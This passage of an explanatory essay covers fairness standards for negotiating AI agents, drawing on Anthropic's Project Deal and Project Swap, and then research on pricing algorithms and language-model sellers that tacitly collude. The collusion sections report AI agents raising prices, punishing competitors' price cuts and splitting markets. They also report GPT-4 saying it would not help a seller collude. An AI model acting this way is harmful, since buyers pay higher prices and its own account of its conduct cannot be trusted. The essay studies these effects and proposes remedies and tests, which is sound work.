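Owners can avoid this contest if they agree on a standard before they deploy their agents. It may help to agree before they know which side of a deal they will be on. An owner who expects to be on each side half the time averages 5 points under a rule that maximizes the total, 3.5 under the Nash solution and 2.86 under equal payoffs. Maximizing the total is then best for everyone, even though it leaves one player with nothing in each deal.

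The argument is much weaker if positions are permanent. A landlord and a tenant rarely swap places, and a player who is always second gets nothing under the rule that picks the largest total. That player has good reason to reject the rule, and the dispute between the agents becomes a dispute between their owners. Settling that dispute once may still take less effort than repeating it in every negotiation.

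NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* cites a *Financial Times* report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic is consulting law firms about "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. One idea is a signed document that verifies a user's instructions and the rules the agent must follow. If two agents could compare these documents before bargaining, they could at least discover that their standards conflict before this prevents a deal.

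A market's rules can also include a standard of fairness. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider auctions as a way for AI agents to allocate resources fairly and resolve conflicting preferences. Someone still has to decide how much each bidder can spend, and that decision largely determines who can win.

### Project Deal: better prices for the stronger model

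Agents can also divide the gains unequally without any dispute over fairness, because one negotiates better. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace that the company ran for 69 employees in December 2025. A Claude model interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded with a budget of $100 each. Nobody could intervene once trading had begun. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

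Those deals came from one of four parallel markets. Two of them, including the real one, used only Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The employees didn't know about this difference until the end.

In the mixed markets, employees with Opus completed about two more deals than those with Haiku. Anthropic also compared items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, and found that Opus got $3.64 more on average. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

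A separate analysis of all four markets estimated that Opus raised the price by $2.68 when selling and lowered it by $2.45 when buying, which are large differences for items with a median price of $12. The two effects nearly cancel out if both sides use Opus, so much of the price benefit of a stronger agent comes from the other side not having one. The estimates may overstate Opus's bargaining skill if it also found better trading partners.

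Employees rated each deal's fairness on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. An average near 4 could result from deals that were unfair in opposite directions, but satisfaction ratings also showed no clear difference between the models.

Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. The split would have had to be at least 20 to 8 to be statistically significant, so some of them may have noticed a difference that the sample was too small to confirm. They also saw the results of all four markets before ranking them, whereas people in an ordinary market would see only one result and have even less chance of noticing a difference.

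Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had chosen. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

### Project Swap: ruthless and cooperative agents

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) describes a more controlled exercise. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and told Claude about their reading tastes in a short chat. Their agents then traded the books, and Anthropic repeated each market dozens of times with different models and instructions.

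Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* describes an experiment with 201 employees in which AI agents negotiated over books. Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, while the other half also had to try to make sure everyone left with a book. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless ones. But ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while using Opus instead of Haiku raised the score by 0.12.

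Being considerate therefore hurt an agent's owner only a little in this market, much less than having the weaker model did. However, the stakes in a book swap among colleagues are low, because a participant who settles for a second choice still gets a book. The result may not hold in a wage negotiation, where a concession can cost thousands of dollars.

The score also has a weakness because, according to Clubic, it used Claude's ranking of the books, not the employee's own. Anthropic compared the two rankings for ten books and found that they agreed on 61% of pairs, where guessing would have matched 50%. The company considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, but an agent could still negotiate very well for a book its owner did not especially want. Anthropic concluded that missing information about the participants did more harm than poor trading.

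Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* reports the researchers compared agents with human brokers, who must pass licensing exams and, if they are American stockbrokers, seek the best available price for their clients. The researchers suggested that AI agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood the client. Such rules could protect people from a weak or careless agent, but a duty to get the client the best price does not determine what would be fair to the other side.

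### What a single score hides

Each standard leaves out different information. The total payoff is 10 for both (10, 0) and (5, 5), so it doesn't show how evenly the players split it. The Nash product is 10 for (5, 2), (2, 5) and (10, 1), so it doesn't show which player got more or how large the total was. A measure of collective welfare would have missed the extra $27 that Opus got for the bike in Project Deal, because the buyer paid it. The modified Coin Game scores show how well a pair did by its best standard, but not which player gave way.

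The case for fixing one standard is still strong. Training needs a definite target, and agents trained on the same standard scored 0.82 or 0.95 when paired in the modified Coin Game, compared with 0.12 in the worst mismatch. Choosing a standard in advance also stops owners from picking whichever one favours them in the next deal, and lets outsiders check whether an agent followed it. For strangers without a common unit of value, the Nash solution is a reasonable default, though they can gain by exaggerating how good their fallback is.

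A fixed fairness standard can repeatedly favour the same people, and its designers may have chosen the units or fallbacks that produce this result. An agent that insists on one standard also fails to reach a deal when it meets another developer's agent with a different rule. A fixed standard therefore suits a marketplace whose operator can impose it on everyone. For agents from independent developers, a short published list of acceptable standards seems safer, provided that the agents still resist demands that no impartial standard supports.

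Evaluators should report each side's payoff and what it would have received if a different agent had represented it. The employees in Project Deal could make that comparison only because Anthropic had run the market four times.

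## Pricing algorithms: cooperation at the customers' expense

Reporting every player's payoff still leaves out people who are affected by the game but don't play it. Shops that compete for the same customers are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each can earn more by undercutting the others but all earn more if none does. When the shops cooperate, their customers pay higher prices. Economists call this tacit collusion if the shops never communicate or agree on anything.

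Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, study it in a standard market model. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the first sells the following number of units to every 100 potential buyers:

100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / D, where D = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1.

The 1 in D represents the option of buying nothing. The Nash equilibrium price in a single round is 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both sellers would charge 1.92. The table applies the formula to both prices and uses consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, to measure their loss. In this model, consumer surplus is 25 × ln D.

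| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit | Buyers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 | 38.8 |
| First 1.92, second 1.47 | 11.8 | 36.8 | 12.5 |
| First 1.47, second 1.92 | 36.8 | 11.8 | 12.5 |
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 0 |

The two profit columns form a prisoner's dilemma in which charging 1.92 is the cooperative move. If both sellers cooperate, together they gain 23 points and the buyers lose almost 39. The buyers lose more than the sellers gain because 27% of potential buyers now buy nothing, compared with 6% at the lower price. Collective welfare, which counts only the players, is highest when both sellers charge 1.92, even though that outcome is the worst of the four when buyers are included.

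Training agents on summed rewards, the simplest remedy in Cleanup, would therefore teach these sellers to charge the monopoly price.

### Sellers that learn to punish

Calvano and colleagues let two Q-learners set prices. Each chooses from 15 prices and remembers only the two prices from the previous period, so it has to estimate the value of 15 prices in 225 situations. Each learner starts by choosing at random and experiments less as time passes. A session ends once neither learner's strategy has changed for 100,000 periods.

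To compare the results, the researchers use the profit gain

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The profit gain is 0% if the sellers earn what they would in the one-round equilibrium and 100% if they earn as much as a monopolist. Across a wide range of learning and exploration settings, it averaged between 70% and 90%. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, it was 85%, or about 32 points per seller on the table's scale. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

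High profits alone don't show that the sellers are colluding, since they may have failed to learn that a lower price would be more profitable. The researchers therefore took pairs that had finished learning and forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller responded by cutting its own price, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54. Both sellers then raised their prices step by step and were usually back at the old level after five to seven periods. This punishment made the original price cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

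After a small forced price cut, both sellers priced even lower in the next period. A system that was simply returning to its earlier prices would not do this, so Calvano and colleagues interpret the further drop as punishment. Two control experiments support this interpretation. Sellers without memory, which cannot punish, and sellers that put little weight on future profits both priced close to the competitive level.

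This pattern of punishment followed by forgiveness is the reciprocity that cooperation training tries to produce. The sellers never settled on grim trigger, presumably because one random experiment would have trapped both in a price war. They are also hard to exploit, since a seller playing a perfect best response to the other's final strategy would have earned only about 0.2% more on average. Tit-for-tat is admirable in the prisoner's dilemma because the game has no third party, but here customers pay for the sellers' cooperation through higher prices.

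### Collusion or poor learning?

One objection is that the training takes too long to matter. Typical sessions lasted hundreds of thousands of periods, which would be several years even if prices changed every few minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise much earlier and that firms can train their algorithms in simulation first. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) also treats learning in the live market as infeasible, so the important question is how an algorithm behaves outside the market it trained in.

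Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing sellers from different sessions. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, because each original pair had learned its own way of coordinating. When the new pairs kept training with exploration switched off, they recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Incompatible conventions, which are a problem in Diplomacy, therefore protect customers only temporarily here.

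Another objection is that Q-learners charge high prices because their exploration is imperfect, a view that *Learning to Charge More* (2025) attributes to Abada and Lambin. In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, Xu and Zhao (2024) find that Q-learners without memory should eventually reach the Nash equilibrium if they explore enough, though the time this takes grows extremely fast as they become more patient. Their result does not cover sellers that remember the last prices and can punish. In the experiments by Calvano and colleagues, profit gains tended to be largest when the sellers explored a lot, which is hard to explain by a lack of exploration.

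Even so, the designers chose how much the sellers explored, and real owners might choose differently. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) analyses a game in which each owner sets its own algorithm's exploration rate to maximise long-run profit. Owners then set higher rates than they would if they chose them together, which weakens the collusion but doesn't eliminate it.

Buyers pay the same high price whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause, because more exploration can correct a mistake but won't undo a profitable strategy.

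### Language models need no training period

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, removed the long training and put GPT-4 in charge of each seller in the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written to itself. It did not know the demand formula or that its competitor was a computer, and it could not communicate. Its only stated goal was to earn the highest long-run profit.

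These instructions had two alternative endings. P1 was an instruction not to take actions that "undermine profitability". P2 was a statement that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level in 21 runs each. With P2, sellers averaged a price of 1.69 and a profit of 28.6, a profit gain of about 55%. P1 led to even higher prices and profits close to a monopolist's.

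To find out why prices were high, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs to an early period and replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The next price rose by 0.039 on average, whereas a sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The procedure also erased the agent's other notes, but that cannot explain why the two sentences had opposite effects. Plans to avoid a price war therefore seem to be one cause of the high prices, though a modest one by this measure.

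The evidence of actual punishment is weaker than for the Q-learners. When a competitor lowered its price by 0.10, a P1 agent lowered its own by about 0.01 in the next period, and a P2 agent by about 0.002. A P1 agent paired with a P2 agent charged more and earned less, so the more cooperative seller could be exploited to some extent.

The August 2026 version adds tests with newer models and instructions. Two GPT-5.2 agents with P1 averaged a profit of 27.2, a profit gain of about 43%. Telling GPT-4 agents that earlier profit is better than later profit left the average price almost unchanged at 1.69, although it should have made collusion harder. The agents' plans mentioned price wars more often, perhaps because the instruction drew their attention to the future.

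Fish and colleagues also tested auctions in which two agents bid for an item worth the same to both. When the instructions stressed that low bids mean low payments, each agent kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value at the auctioneer's expense, compared with 0.6% when the instructions stressed winning.

Sellers can also divide a market instead of raising a price together. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which language-model firms that sold several goods came to specialise, again without communicating. It also cites work by Affonso on platforms and sellers that separately learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, harming consumers without any agreement.

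### When the sellers differ

Most of these experiments pair a model with a copy of itself. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the pairing, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told patient agents to maximise profit over a long horizon and short-sighted agents to maximise it over a short one.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
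|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more price data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learner | 2% to 8% |
| One large model, one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |

Differences between sellers in patience, data or type of algorithm weakened collusion, and adding a fifth seller nearly ended it. When the sellers' models differed in size, the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed, so the difference did not help buyers.

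In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) mixed cheap models from four companies in markets with four sellers. When all four sellers used the same model, the profit gain was 79% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for DeepSeek's model. GPT-5 nano gained nothing, but its customers were no better off, because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove buyers away. The profit gain therefore doesn't always reflect how much buyers lose.

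Mixing models did not by itself reduce collusion. Markets with two Gemini sellers were more collusive than expected from the single-model markets, and those with two Claude sellers were less collusive than expected. Only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini charged the highest prices throughout. Claude and DeepSeek charged slightly less, took customers from Gemini and earned more, so an authority that pursued only the seller that raised prices would miss those that profited most.

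The results also depend on the model and the prompt. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.1 to repeat the experiment by Fish and colleagues. P1 again led to higher prices than P2, but only 5% of P1 runs exceeded the monopoly price. The average price with P2 was below the competitive level, so there was no collusion with that prompt.

All these markets are simulations. The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which used simpler pricing software. According to Lee's summary of a study by Assad and colleagues, margins rose in local duopolies after both stations adopted such software, but not when only one did.

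### Putting the buyers into the objective

A designer could include the buyers' losses in each seller's objective, along with its own profit. Suppose each seller subtracts 0.3 points from its profit for every point the buyers lose. With the figures from the table at the start of this section, charging 1.92 together then gives each seller 33.8 − 0.3 × 38.8 = 22.2, slightly less than the 22.3 from competing, so the sellers no longer have a reason to cooperate.

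That weight is enough only if the sellers are limited to these two prices. If they could choose any price, they would still prefer to settle together on about 1.72. In this model, the weight has to reach roughly one half before they no longer gain by jointly raising the price. At that weight, competing sellers would charge about 1.24 and earn 12 points each instead of 22. Few owners would voluntarily accept such a loss, and as with other prosocial rewards, a rival that kept its agent selfish would benefit.

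An authority can instead change the payoffs for everyone. At the monopoly price, each seller overcharges its customers by 0.45 per unit on about 36.5 units, or 16.5 points in total, and gains 11.5. If it had to pay double damages and had a 35% chance of being caught, the expected penalty would be 11.55, just enough to cancel the gain. The authority would first have to work out what the competitive price would have been, which is far easier in a simulation than in a real market.

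Garra compared three remedies in the DeepSeek market. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but did not remove the collusion. Subtracting expected damages from profits brought P1 prices close to the competitive level. The strongest remedy was a randomised third seller that competed for the same buyers, though in practice someone would have to run it. Similarly, Lee reports that in a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, outside enforcement reduced collusion and a ban in the prompt did not. But Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion, so how well a warning works may depend on the model.

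Developers can also test for harmful cooperation before they release an agent. A test suite could include markets and auctions alongside games such as Cleanup, record outsiders' payoffs, and give a low score to agents whose cooperation harms outsiders. Fish and colleagues built tests of this kind in 2025 and found that models from several companies tended to overcharge, to varying degrees. Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts could obtain a firm's algorithm and run it in a simulated version of its market. Forcing a price cut in the simulation would show how the algorithm punishes such cuts. Asking the agent is no substitute for testing it, since GPT-4 answered Fish and colleagues that it would not help a seller collude.

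### The same payoffs, opposite effects

A test based only on the players' payoffs cannot distinguish good cooperation from bad. The sellers' profits of 36.8, 33.8, 22.3 and 11.8 have the same order as the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and an agent that receives only its own rewards learns the same behavior from both. When Piche and colleagues trained language models on the dilemma, they called the two moves A and B, so the game contained no information about whether cooperating would hurt anyone else.

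Even a description of the agents' moves may not show whether they are cooperating at their customers' expense. Two fishing fleets that agree to catch less may be saving the stock, which would leave fish for their customers in later years, or they may be limiting supply to raise the price of fish when the stock is in no danger. The fleets could earn the same profits in both cases. To tell the cases apart, an agent needs to know what happens to the fish and to the people who buy them.

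Language models could at least use such information, because they can read that a player is a shop and that its customers are paying. It is unknown whether training them to cooperate makes them use it. The pricing experiments used ready-made models with no additional training on social dilemmas. A direct test would be to take a model trained with Advantage Alignment on the unlabelled dilemma, have two copies set the sellers' prices in this market, and compare those prices with the original model's.
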